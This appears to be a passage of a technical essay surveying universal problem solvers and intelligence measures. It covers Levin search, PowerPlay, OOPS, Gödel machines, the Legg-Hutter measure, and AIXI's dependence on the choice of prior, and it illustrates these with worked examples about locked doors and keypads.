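Two primitives that logicians call S and K, with a single way of combining them, can express every computable function. A tiny basis can therefore have a closure that covers everything, but useful programs written in it would be extremely long. Momennejad and Raileanu prefer a basis that gives short descriptions of successful solutions, which helps an agent find them sooner.

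The closure also resembles the "achievable" problems of the previous section, since it may contain a solution that the agent never finds. Combining thoughts cannot give the agent an action it lacks, such as typing a 9 on a keypad that has no 9 key.

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that two gaps separate current AI from open-ended intelligence. One, the *vocabulary gap*, is the difficulty of inventing new primitives instead of recombining old ones. They consider a new primitive useful if it both shortens the solutions to a family of tasks by more than its own length and lets the agent solve some tasks that were previously beyond its search budget.

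For example, suppose an agent builds programs from a set of ten instructions and has time to try a little over a million of them. It can try every program of up to six instructions. A task whose solution repeats the same three-instruction routine four times is far out of reach, because the solution is twelve instructions long and there are a trillion programs of that length. If the agent adds the routine to its set as an eleventh instruction, the solution is four instructions long, and there are only about 16,000 programs of that length or shorter.

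However, the new instruction is only an abbreviation. The agent could have written the same program without it, and with unlimited time would have. If the vocabulary is already universal, the vocabulary gap therefore affects only speed, which the criterion ignores. A new sensor or tool is different because it can make new observations or actions possible.

The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping. Sometimes the agent has a clear standard but gets its answer late, as when a drug candidate needs years of trials. Cao and Yang are more concerned with cases where the agent's current standard can't measure the primitive's value at all. For instance, the value of the concept of entropy became clear through theories and technologies that people developed only after they had the concept.

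This is a serious problem for an agent that has to choose what to keep. The criterion doesn't require that choice, since it counts every solvable problem, valuable or not. But an agent with a fixed verifier can still fail the criterion if some solvable problems have tests that it can never run.

### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a method by which an agent invents its own tasks and keeps a growing stock of skills. The agent has a current solver and a list of the tasks it can already solve. Each round goes as follows:

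1. A search procedure generates a candidate program and gives it limited time.
2. The program invents a task and a modification of the solver. It can do these in either order, so it may pick a task to suit a skill.
3. The program tries to show that the old solver fails at the new task, while the modified solver succeeds at it and at every task on the list.
4. If this works, the agent adds the task to the list, keeps the modified solver and starts the next round. If not, the search continues with other programs.

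One version orders the candidates by a form of Levin's universal search, which favours short, fast programs. Tasks can include limits on time and memory, so "open door 3 in half the time" can count as a new task.

Suppose the solver is a notebook containing the codes for doors 1, 2 and 3. A program proposes the task "open door 4" and writes 7391 in the notebook. If the code works and the other three are still there, the agent accepts the change. If the notebook was full and the program overwrote the code for door 2, the agent rejects the change. But if the first three codes follow a simple pattern, a program could replace them with a rule and use the freed space for door 4's code.

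The agent can record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks affected by a change to the solver. In a changing world, it checks old skills by replaying recorded observations and testing whether the solver still takes the same actions. This protects the agent from forgetting the code for door 2, but it doesn't detect that the code has stopped working because someone changed the lock.

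Unlike the basic criterion, PowerPlay has the agent recognise its successes and keep its skills. It is less clear whether PowerPlay reaches every solvable task, because it always accepts the first new task it can find and validate. Schmidhuber acknowledges that easy tasks "may at least temporarily prevent it from learning to solve hard tasks".

A counting argument suggests that the delay is temporary if storage is unlimited. Suppose some program could invent a hard task, add the skill and complete the checks with effort below a limit c, however long the list has become. This is plausible if new skills leave the old parts of the solver untouched. If programs have to write out the tasks they invent, only finitely many tasks can be added with effort below c. PowerPlay never accepts the same task twice, so it eventually runs out of them and reaches the hard one, unless the solver has already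 learned it. For tasks of this kind that the agent can check and retry, PowerPlay would meet the criterion.

With limited storage, PowerPlay can't even go on forever. A solver with n bits of storage has at most 2ⁿ possible versions, and the agent never returns to an earlier one, because each lacks a skill that all later versions have. So it must eventually accept its last task. By then it may have filled its notebook with easy codes that it isn't allowed to discard. Schmidhuber also describes a variant of PowerPlay that can forget a skill if the total resources it needs to solve tasks fall by enough.

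None of this is a strong objection to PowerPlay as Schmidhuber intended it. He wanted a practical solver that becomes more general over time, and wrote that it didn't need to be universal. He also warned that skills learned from self-invented tasks may not help with tasks that people set, and could even slow the search for solutions to those tasks.

### Does intelligence begin with forming problems?

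PowerPlay invents its tasks, but its designer still decides what can count as a task. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to any account of general intelligence that starts from given goals. In their view, intelligence begins earlier, with "the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". Their main example is the living organism, which is a solution to problems that nobody stated beforehand. We can work out what those problems were only by looking at how the organism lives.

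They also consider whether a universal goal could avoid favouring some goals over others. They call the idea absurd because, they argue, any actions that serve one part of such a goal would harm another. The key that breaks in the first door it opens raises the same difficulty, and posing the problems one at a time avoids it in both cases.

Weinbaum and Veitas's main objection also has a good reply. The criterion's list of problems can include every test that a program can run, so it already contains any problem that an agent forms and can check by program. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves say that they do not depart "in any radical sense" from understanding intelligence as a general capacity to solve problems.

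The list of problems can stay fixed even when agents evolve new senses, if every finite string of symbols counts as a possible observation from the start, including strings that no existing sense organ produces. Otherwise the list can change. An animal without eyes has no observations of colour, so no test about colour applies to its histories. If its descendants evolve eyes, new problems appear.

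But such a list gives the agent no reason to work on one problem before another. A test for whether the agent has ever stacked exactly 412 pebbles counts as much as a test for whether it has found food. An animal that stacked the pebbles first would probably starve, though the order would do no harm to an agent with unlimited time, which could eventually get to every problem.

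## Universal search: solving every problem whose answer can be checked

An agent that eventually gets to every problem still needs a way to solve each one. If it can check answers, it can use Levin's search for all of them without knowing anything else about the problems. Trying every possible answer in order would also succeed eventually, but Levin's search tries programs instead, which can be enormously faster.

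### Levin's search

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the search, which has four steps:

1. List all programs for some universal computer, written as strings of bits.
2. Run them side by side, giving a program p of length l(p) bits a share 2^(−l(p)) of the running time.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, check it with the verifier.
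4. Stop at the first output that passes.

The check is essential because a program can output anything. Programs that never halt don't block the search, since each one uses only its own share of the time.

The programs' shares of the time must not add up to more than 1. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so if every string were a program, the ten-bit programs alone would take up all the time. The usual remedy is a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. If you produce an endless string of bits by tossing a coin, the string begins with a given program p with probability 2^(−l(p)), which is p's share. It can't begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

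Now suppose that program p produces a correct answer, and that running it and checking the answer takes t steps. After N steps of the whole search, p has had N × 2^(−l(p)) of them. It therefore finishes when N reaches 2^(l(p)) × t, unless another program has succeeded first:

> search time ≤ 2^(l(p)) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

For a 10-bit program that needs 100 steps, the limit is 1,024 × 100, or about 100,000 steps. For a 40-bit program that needs the same 100 steps, it is about 10^14 steps, which would take 30 hours on a computer that does a billion steps per second. For a 100-bit program, the same computer would take four million billion years.

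Nobody can run infinitely many programs at once, so the search works in phases. In phase i it runs each program of up to i bits from the beginning, for 2^(i−l(p)) steps. The 10-bit program gets 64 steps in phase 16, which isn't enough, and 128 steps in phase 17. The first seventeen phases together take at most about 262,000 steps. In general, working in phases makes the search at most four times slower.

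A cruder schedule numbers the programs and runs the first at every second step, the second at every second remaining step, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 50 gets one step in 2^50, while Levin's search would give it at least about one in 2,500. But Hutter points out that Levin's search is itself a program on the list. The crude schedule runs that program along with all the others, so it is slower than Levin's search only by a fixed factor.

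Suppose a keypad displays a 2,000-digit square number and opens for its 1,000-digit square root. An agent that tries codes in order may need 10^1000 tries. If some 200-bit program computes square roots, and takes a million steps to compute and check this one, Levin's search through programs multiplies that time by about 2^200 and finds the code within about 10^66 steps. That many steps would still take far longer than the age of the universe. But the factor 2^200 stays the same as the numbers get longer, while each extra digit in the code makes trying codes in order ten times slower. The search finds even a code that follows no rule, because some program prints that code.

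Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, states the result for a whole class of problems. If the best program takes f(k) steps on a problem of size k, Levin's search takes at most a constant times f(k). So if a fast program exists for some class of checkable puzzles, Levin's search is also fast, where "fast" refers only to how the time grows with the size of the puzzle.

In practice the constant matters a great deal. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". The same idea adds little overhead when there are only a few candidates. A programmer who can't decide between two search methods can run both in parallel and wait at most about twice as long as the better one would take alone.

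### Checking proofs instead of answers

Levin's search is much less useful when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers). The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a constant times n^2.81. According to Hutter, checking a product takes about as long as computing it, and Levin's search would have to run that check a vast number of times.

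Hutter's own algorithm checks proofs instead. It is meant for well-defined problems, which *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains as problems whose solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time limits that are quick to compute. The algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program p* that solves it. Then three processes run in parallel:

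- One process, with 10 percent of the time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for a proof that some program p always gives the same result as p*, and does so within a time limit t_p(x) for each input x.
- Another process, also with 10 percent, calculates these limits for the actual input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The remaining 80 percent goes to running the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a run finishes.

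For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that

> total time ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p don't depend on the input. The 5 comes from the repeated runs. The last run needs at most 2 × t_p(x) steps, and the earlier runs together need no more than the last, which makes 4 × t_p(x). Since these runs get only 80 percent of the time, the total is 5 × t_p(x). Hutter later reduced the factor to barely more than 1, as Schmidhuber reports.

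The difficulty is now in c_p, which includes the time needed to find the proof and doubles with each additional bit of the proof's length. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, makes c_p greater than 10^300. If a much faster way to multiply matrices exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm will be nearly as fast on large enough matrices, even if no human discovers the method. But those matrices would be far too large for any real computer.

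The guarantee also covers only programs that someone could prove correct. This restriction lets Hutter avoid the difficulty that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones. The algorithm doesn't help if nobody can specify the problem formally.

The universal problem-solving criterion sets no limit on running time, so the speed of Hutter's algorithm doesn't help meet it. If p* is a working program, running it already solves the problem. The algorithm adds new solutions only when the specification isn't itself a program that someone can run.

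### Reusing earlier solutions

Both of these searches start from scratch on every problem, even one almost the same as the last. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, works through a series of tasks and stores each successful program. Later programs can't alter a stored program, but they can call it, or copy it and edit the copy. Calling it takes only a few instructions, so a solution that would be very long without the stored program can be a short program, which gets a large share of the search time.

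For each new task, OOPS gives half its time to extensions of the most recent successful program and half to new programs. It needs to test the extensions only on the new task. They can't change how the stored program solves the earlier tasks, because a program receives further instructions only if it requests them, and the stored program finishes those tasks without requesting any. If the aim is a single program for the whole series, a new program has to pass all the tasks so far.

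OOPS needs at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same initial weighting of programs, ignoring some hardware overhead. It loses a factor of two by dividing its time between extensions and new programs, another by repeatedly doubling its time limits, and a third by undoing the changes that failed programs make to memory.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks in a row. In the first 30, it had to write k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30. It found a program that solved all of them in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The other 30 were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from peg to peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With k disks, the shortest solution has 2^k − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solved every version. The program used earlier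 code to change the order in which the search tried further instructions, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

The experiment depended on a helpful choice of tasks. Unlike PowerPlay, OOPS doesn't invent easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task would have taken alone. Useful programs also become harder to find as stored programs accumulate. Earlier solutions may not help, but Schmidhuber guarantees that OOPS will exploit them if doing so is quicker than starting afresh, and will lose little time if it isn't.

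### Universal solvers that use chance

Achille and Soatto extend Levin's result to solvers that make random choices. They are mainly interested in large language models (LLMs), which can reason by writing out intermediate steps, choosing each piece of text at random from a learned distribution.

Running time alone is a misleading measure for such solvers. Suppose a solver must find a 20-bit code by trying the roughly one million possibilities one by one. A second solver guesses the first ten bits at random and then tries the 1,024 ways to complete them. It finishes about a thousand times sooner, but its guess is right only about once in a thousand attempts. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful path by its probability and call the smallest such ratio the *proper time*, τ. For both solvers, τ is about a million.

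They call a solver U *universal* if, for every checkable problem and every solver A that solves it, there is a constant C_A such that

> τ_U(x) ≤ C_A × τ_A(x) for every instance x of the problem.

The constant may depend on A but not on x. Their existence theorem shows that such solvers exist. One of them picks a program A at random with probability m(A) and then runs it. A successful path of A now also requires picking A first, so its probability is multiplied by m(A). The proper time therefore grows by a factor of 1/m(A), apart from a constant for the overhead of simulating A. With m(A) = 2^(−l(A)), this is the same factor as in Levin's bound. Any two universal solvers are within a constant factor of each other, since each can find and run the other.

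An agent shouldn't pick programs at random and run each one to the end, because the first might never halt. Even without the programs that run forever, the average running time could still be infinite, because some programs that are very unlikely to be picked take long enough to outweigh their rarity. The agent does better to keep several programs going and divide its time among them. Achille and Soatto conclude that an LLM is not an optimal solver on its own and needs a suitable search procedure around it. Their theorem proves that universal solvers exist, but it doesn't establish that any particular LLM is one.

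The link Achille and Soatto draw between speed-up and shared information follows from the same bound. The search time is 2^ℓ × T, where T is the length of the successful path and ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe it, given what the solver already knows. Shortening that description by one bit halves the search time. In their example, a prompt with ten bits of relevant information can make the search about 1,024 times faster. Adding a frequently used routine to the solver's vocabulary has a similar effect.

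How much learning can speed up the search depends on where the problems come from. If a locksmith generates all door codes with a random process that takes only 20 bits to describe, past codes can speed up the search for the next one by a factor of at most about a million, no matter how many the agent has seen. The speedup can keep growing only if the source has no such limit. Achille and Soatto argue that human text is such a source, because it keeps referring to an unlimited stock of facts, some often and most very rarely.

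A solver also needs to learn less if it has more time. Suppose a search would take 2^40 steps without any learning. A solver that has to finish in 2^30 steps must shorten the search by a factor of 2^10, so it needs ten bits of relevant information from its past.

### What universal search needs

Levin's search can promise to solve a problem only if three conditions hold:

- *A verifier.* The agent must have a test that accepts every correct answer after finitely many steps and never accepts a wrong one. The test may run forever on a wrong answer, because this uses up only the share of the program that produced it.
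- *Unlimited free retries.* A failed attempt may take time, but it must leave the agent as able to solve the problem as it was before.
- *Problems that wait.* A correct answer must still be correct, and the agent must still be able to submit it, whenever the search finds it.

Each condition excludes some familiar problems. An agent looking for the original string behind a hash can't verify that a matching string is the original. A safe may allow only one try. A door may lock permanently at noon, while the agent is still trying short programs.

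A problem can also change in response to attempts to solve it. Suppose a lock resets after each wrong code so that the code just tried becomes the correct one. If its first guess is wrong, an agent that never repeats a code will never open the lock, because the correct code is always one it has already ruled out. Typing any code twice in a row would open it.

When all three conditions hold, the different meanings of "solvable" largely coincide. If a correct answer exists and the agent can submit it, some program prints that answer, and the search reaches this program after finitely many steps. The problem is therefore achievable, findable and computably findable.

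The agent can also handle an endless list of such problems, as long as work on one doesn't affect the others. It can give problem j a share 2^(−j) of its time and run a separate Levin search within each share. If a program p solves problem j in t steps, including the check, the agent solves the problem within 2^j × 2^(l(p)) × t steps. For the fifth problem on the list and a 10-bit program that needs 100 steps, this is about 3.3 million steps. The agent spends time on problems without a solution forever, but it still solves the rest.

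The agent therefore meets the universal problem-solving criterion for problems of this kind, and so does an agent that simply lists candidates. The searching agent makes no inferences, although the shares of time it allots act much like a prior.

The conditions are realistic for some kinds of work. Achille and Soatto's construction requires that an attempt can be restarted or rolled back. They say today's AI agents can do this when they write code against unit tests, prove theorems with a proof checker, or use tools in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from the outside world). They call the setting "admittedly narrow", since in most real problems the agent also has to learn from data what counts as success.

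### Acting in a world that doesn't reset

Levin's search relies on programs not disturbing one another when they run side by side. Programs that share control of a body usually do disturb one another. Suppose an agent stands in a long row of rooms with an exit at each end. One program always goes left and another always goes right, and either alone would get the agent out. But if the agent alternates between them at every step, it moves back and forth between two rooms and never reaches an exit.

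Giving each program a long uninterrupted turn would solve this problem, but each program would then start wherever the previous one had left the agent, and some mistakes, such as breaking a key, can't be undone. A reset avoids this by starting every program from the same state. Schmidhuber designed OOPS for environments that can be reset, such as a simulated robot arm. With a real arm, which may not return exactly to its earlier position, he says the method loses its theoretical foundation and becomes a rule of thumb.

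Checking is also harder when the aim is to do well over a whole lifetime. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) points out that the only direct way to measure how much reward a behaviour earns over a lifetime is to run it for a lifetime. An agent could therefore test only one program this way.

He also gives an example in which the problem changes from trial to trial. In trial n, an agent may open one of two boxes. The left one contains 100n Swiss francs and the right one 2^n. The left box is better for the first nine trials, with 900 francs against 512 in trial nine. In trial ten the right box is better, with 1,024 francs against 1,000. After nine trials, a search for the policy with the best record would choose "always open the left box". To choose correctly in trial ten, the agent has to infer the next amounts from how the earlier ones grew.

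One response is to search in a model of the world instead of the world itself. Schmidhuber outlines an agent with two copies of OOPS. One searches for a program that predicts observations and rewards, and the other searches for a plan that earns a high reward according to that program. The agent can test many plans in the model because failures there do no damage in the real world. But a plan that works in the model may fail outside it, so any guarantee depends on how good the model is. Schmidhuber left open whether this is close to the best use of limited computing time.

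His *Gödel machine* replaces trials with proofs. It initially follows an ordinary policy for acting while searching for proofs about itself. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, its utility function, and whatever its designer knows about the environment. It can rewrite any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

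Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying home to think. It can then make that one change and work out the details later.

According to his *global optimality theorem*, if the axioms are consistent, making each rewrite is better than waiting for any other rewrite that the search might find later. The alternative to making the rewrite is to keep searching, and the value of searching includes every later rewrite it might lead to, so a proof that making the rewrite is better takes all of them into account.

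The theorem does not guarantee how good the machine will be if it never finds a proof. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to miss some real improvements because it cannot prove them. It may also run out of time before finding a proof that does exist. A Gödel machine whose axioms imply that the code is 7391 could prove this and open the safe that allows one try. If its axioms leave all 10,000 codes equally likely, no proof can identify the right one.

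## How universal intelligence measures rank agents differently

An agent that can't prove which code opens a safe can still estimate which code is most likely to work. AIXI, the agent Hutter proposed in 2000, chooses all its actions by weighing probabilities this way. It also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter published in 2007. Like the universal problem-solving criterion, this measure covers a vast class of environments, but the two can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

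### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turn this into a formula:

> Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments e in E, of 2^(−K(e)) × V(π, e)

- Υ (upsilon) is the score of the policy π.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, e) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in e.
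- K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of e, so the weight 2^(−K(e)) is larger for simpler environments.

The limit on total reward determines how to compare early reward with late reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total of 90 and the second has 36. The second takes the lead only after cycle 640.

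Which of two agents is better can depend on how far ahead one looks. The usual solution is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward t cycles away by γ^t for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 cycles away loses more than 99 percent of its value. Legg and Hutter didn't want their measure to depend on a choice of γ, so they capped the total reward instead. The rules of each environment then determine how much late success counts.

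Legg and Hutter rank several agents by informal argument, since nobody can exactly compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity that determines each environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. A simple learner scores higher if it keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, takes the action that looks best 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. It can't play good chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Learners that remember more or plan further ahead score higher still.

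AIXI gets the maximum score. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the observations so far in that environment, given the actions AIXI took.
2. It uses these weights to work out the expected future reward of every possible way of continuing.
3. It takes the first action of the best continuation.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. Other agents can still earn more in particular environments. For example, if AIXI has one try at opening a safe, it enters the code with the most weight. That may well be 0000, which has a short description, in which case AIXI fails to open a safe whose code is 7391.

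### A thorough agent and a hasty one

For example, three environments might have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Each contains one locked door and gives a single reward of 1/t if the agent opens the door in cycle t. A thorough agent opens all three doors, but each only in cycle 1,000. A hasty agent opens the door in the first environment in cycle 1 and never opens the others.

| Environment | Weight | Reward of the thorough agent | Reward of the hasty agent |
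|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.000875 | 0.5 |
| Meets the criterion | | yes | no |

The hasty agent scores about 570 times as high, although only the thorough agent meets the criterion. Even if the thorough agent opened every door in cycle 2, it would score only 0.4375. If the reward were 1 regardless of when a door was opened, the thorough agent would score 0.875 and the hasty agent 0.5. But even without time pressure, the weights can give a higher score to an agent that solves fewer problems. An agent that opens only the second and third doors scores at most 0.375, while an agent that opens only the first can score 0.5.

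The measure also treats intelligence as graded, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it, while the criterion is all-or-nothing. An agent that fails in a single environment with a complexity of 40 bits loses less than a trillionth of a point on the measure but fails the criterion.

Early behaviour can decide almost the entire score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a discounted version of the measure, with scores between 0 and 1, and show that two agents that act alike for long enough at the start must score nearly the same. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, their scores differ by at most 0.00004 if they act alike for the first 200 cycles. An agent that copies AIXI for 200 cycles and then does nothing would therefore score almost as high as AIXI. If an agent instead did nothing for 200 cycles and then solved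 every problem it met, it would score about the same as an agent that never does anything.

The measure and the criterion also treat luck differently. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Every "Yes" wins a note and every "No" loses one, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player says "Yes". The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter consider "Yes" the intelligent answer because it is the most likely to succeed given what the player knows. The criterion depends only on the outcome, so if the problem is "survive the thirteenth question", the player who says "No" solves it.

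### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

Even a small change in an environment's complexity, K, can greatly change its weight, because the weight is 2^−K. If switching to a different universal computer adds ten bits to K, the weight falls by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter thought that the choice of computer made little difference, because for reasonable computers it changes K by only a small constant.

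The choice of computer matters less for an agent that only predicts. On a sequence that follows a computable rule, a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors, because the agent sees the next symbol whether or not its guess was right. An agent that acts sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct a *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy.

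Suppose the policy is "keep pressing the green button". Leike and Hutter define an environment for this policy. As long as the agent presses the button, the environment behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect. After any other action, it gives no reward forever, which they call going to hell. They choose a universal computer on which this environment has a very short program, so the environment gets about 99 percent of the weight and the original prior gets the remaining 1 percent.

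While AIXI presses the button, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the 99 percent never changes. Any other action leads to hell with 99 percent probability. If AIXI measures future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, such an action is worth less than 0.01 even if everything goes perfectly in the other 1 percent of cases. AIXI therefore keeps pressing the button as long as it expects doing so to be worth more than 0.01.

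The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment, including the true one, a weight above zero. That isn't enough for AIXI to learn the truth, because it can discover that the threat is empty only by doing what the threat deters. The computer that defines the prior doesn't have to be very unusual. In this example, it can imitate the original computer with only seven extra bits per program.

AIXI can perform very badly as a result. In one example from Leike and Hutter, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI follows this policy and does worse than an agent that tosses a coin. The dogma can't hold AIXI to a policy this way if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because later punishment then can't deter it.

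Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about its first m cycles. On the computer they choose, every program begins with m random bits that scramble the agent's actions. For example, a 1 in the fifth place swaps left and right in cycle 5. Averaged over all scramblings, every action has the same expected result, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

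### Scores and Pareto optimality

The choice of computer can also reverse the scores. Leike and Hutter choose one that puts 99.9 percent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Another choice of computer gives the policy "do nothing" a score very close to the maximum.

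Another standard, *Pareto optimality*, doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is too.

If a rival gets more reward in some environment than an agent that always turns left, the rival must at some point do something else, such as turn right in cycle 5. Another computable environment produces the same observations up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after a left turn in that cycle and 0 forever after a right turn. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good as the first agent in every environment. The same construction works for any policy and any rival. The criterion has a similar problem if it counts every test on histories.

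A stricter version, *balanced* Pareto optimality, uses the weights again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a policy has this property exactly when it has the maximum Legg-Hutter score. The property therefore depends on the choice of computer, as the score does, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory".

### Why AIXI can leave a solvable problem unsolved

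With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can fail the criterion in a building where every door is easy to open. It keeps pressing its button and never touches a keypad, even if opening a door would bring far more reward.

AIXI can also fail without a strange prior, because exploring means giving up reward. Suppose it has learned everything about a room except the two-digit code for one door. Each press of a green button in the room gives a reward of 0.5, and each cycle behind the door gives 1. Trying a code takes a cycle and gives no reward. If all the remaining codes are equally likely and γ = 0.95, searching is worth more than pressing the button only if at most 29 codes remain. There are 100 possible codes, so AIXI presses the button forever. The keypad allows any number of tries, so the criterion requires the agent to open the door, and an agent that types the codes in order does so within 100 cycles.

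Raising γ makes it worthwhile for AIXI to search for longer codes, but only up to some length. With γ = 0.99, it would search for a two-digit code but not a three-digit one. Legg and Hutter discuss a form of discounting in which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, much as people of age k rarely plan more than k years ahead. With this discounting, AIXI would eventually find it worthwhile to search for a code of any fixed length. But Leike and Hutter's theorem about dogmatic priors also applies to this form of discounting.

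AIXI also has no reason to solve a problem, such as opening a door, unless doing so leads to reward. A designer can reward it for solving any particular problem, but if it has time for only one of two problems, it works on the one with the higher expected reward.

### What AIXI's defenders can say

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the computers in their proofs are unnatural, and they hope the results will help researchers find a natural one. But "natural" is hard to define. One proposal is to accept only computers that can imitate, and be imitated by, a standard reference computer using few extra bits. Someone would still have to choose the reference computer. The limit on extra bits would also have to be very small, because a computer that is dogmatic about a simple policy such as "keep pressing the green button" isn't much harder to describe than an ordinary one.

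Another common reply is that the prior stops mattering once there is enough data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, reports this as a standard response to the same worry about prediction. The reply works well for prediction and partly for AIXI. While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the truth. But the data never include the results of actions that AIXI doesn't take, so it may never find out that another policy is better.

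Defenders can also restrict the environments. Leike and Hutter point to a class in which the agent sees the full state of its environment and can't get permanently stuck. Bayesian agents like AIXI eventually do as well as possible there, whatever their prior, if they look further and further ahead over time. For wider classes, one can add deliberate exploration to AIXI, but the resulting agent no longer maximises the Legg-Hutter score.

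The strongest reply is probably that AIXI was never meant to guarantee success. Legg and Hutter offer a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random. Leike and Hutter still think that AIXI may serve as a "gold standard" for AI. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of online essays, argues that researchers should state AIXI's limitations rigorously within the theory and can probably repair many of them there.

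These replies make a reasonable case for AIXI as an ideal, at least once someone has fixed a sensible prior. They don't show that AIXI meets the criterion, which requires success in every environment in the class, because an agent with a high average can still fail in any one of them.

### Letting environments vote

One could try to avoid the trouble with weights by comparing agents without them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats the comparison of two agents as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. The paper assumes that agents and environments are deterministic to keep the mathematics simple.

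A single environment can't rank agents fairly. For any clever agent, there is another that ignores all its observations and earns the same reward by repeating the actions the clever agent would take in that environment. A measure of intelligence therefore needs many environments and a rule for combining the results.

With finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow rules out a satisfactory method. Suppose the method must respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two. If there are at least three candidates, as there are here ("A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal"), the only such method is to let one voter decide everything. With infinitely many voters, there are other methods, and each corresponds to a *free ultrafilter*. This is a list of winning blocs of voters that obeys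 four rules:

- If a bloc wins, so does any larger bloc that contains it, and the empty bloc never wins.
- If two blocs both win, so does the bloc of voters who belong to both.
- For any bloc, either it wins or the bloc of all the other voters wins.
- No single voter is a winning bloc.

Therefore, no finite bloc can win. Since no single voter wins alone, for each voter, the bloc of everyone else does. By the second rule, the bloc of everyone except any given million voters also wins, so those million lose.

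The simplest environments therefore have no special influence. Suppose an infinite numbered list of environments each has a door that gives a reward of 1/t, as before. The thorough agent opens every door in cycle 1,000. If a hasty agent opens all but a million of the doors in cycle 1 and never opens the rest, it still wins under every free ultrafilter. Like the Legg-Hutter measure, the vote can favour an agent that fails the criterion.

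If the hasty agent opens only the even-numbered doors, it gets the votes of the even-numbered environments, and the thorough agent gets those of the odd-numbered ones. One of these blocs must win, but which one depends on the ultrafilter. Free ultrafilters provably exist, but nobody can write down a concrete example. Alexander's method therefore replaces the dependence on a universal computer with a dependence on an unspecifiable ultrafilter. He uses it mainly to prove general theorems comparing the intelligence of related agents, which don't require a concrete ultrafilter.

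### AIXI in recent research

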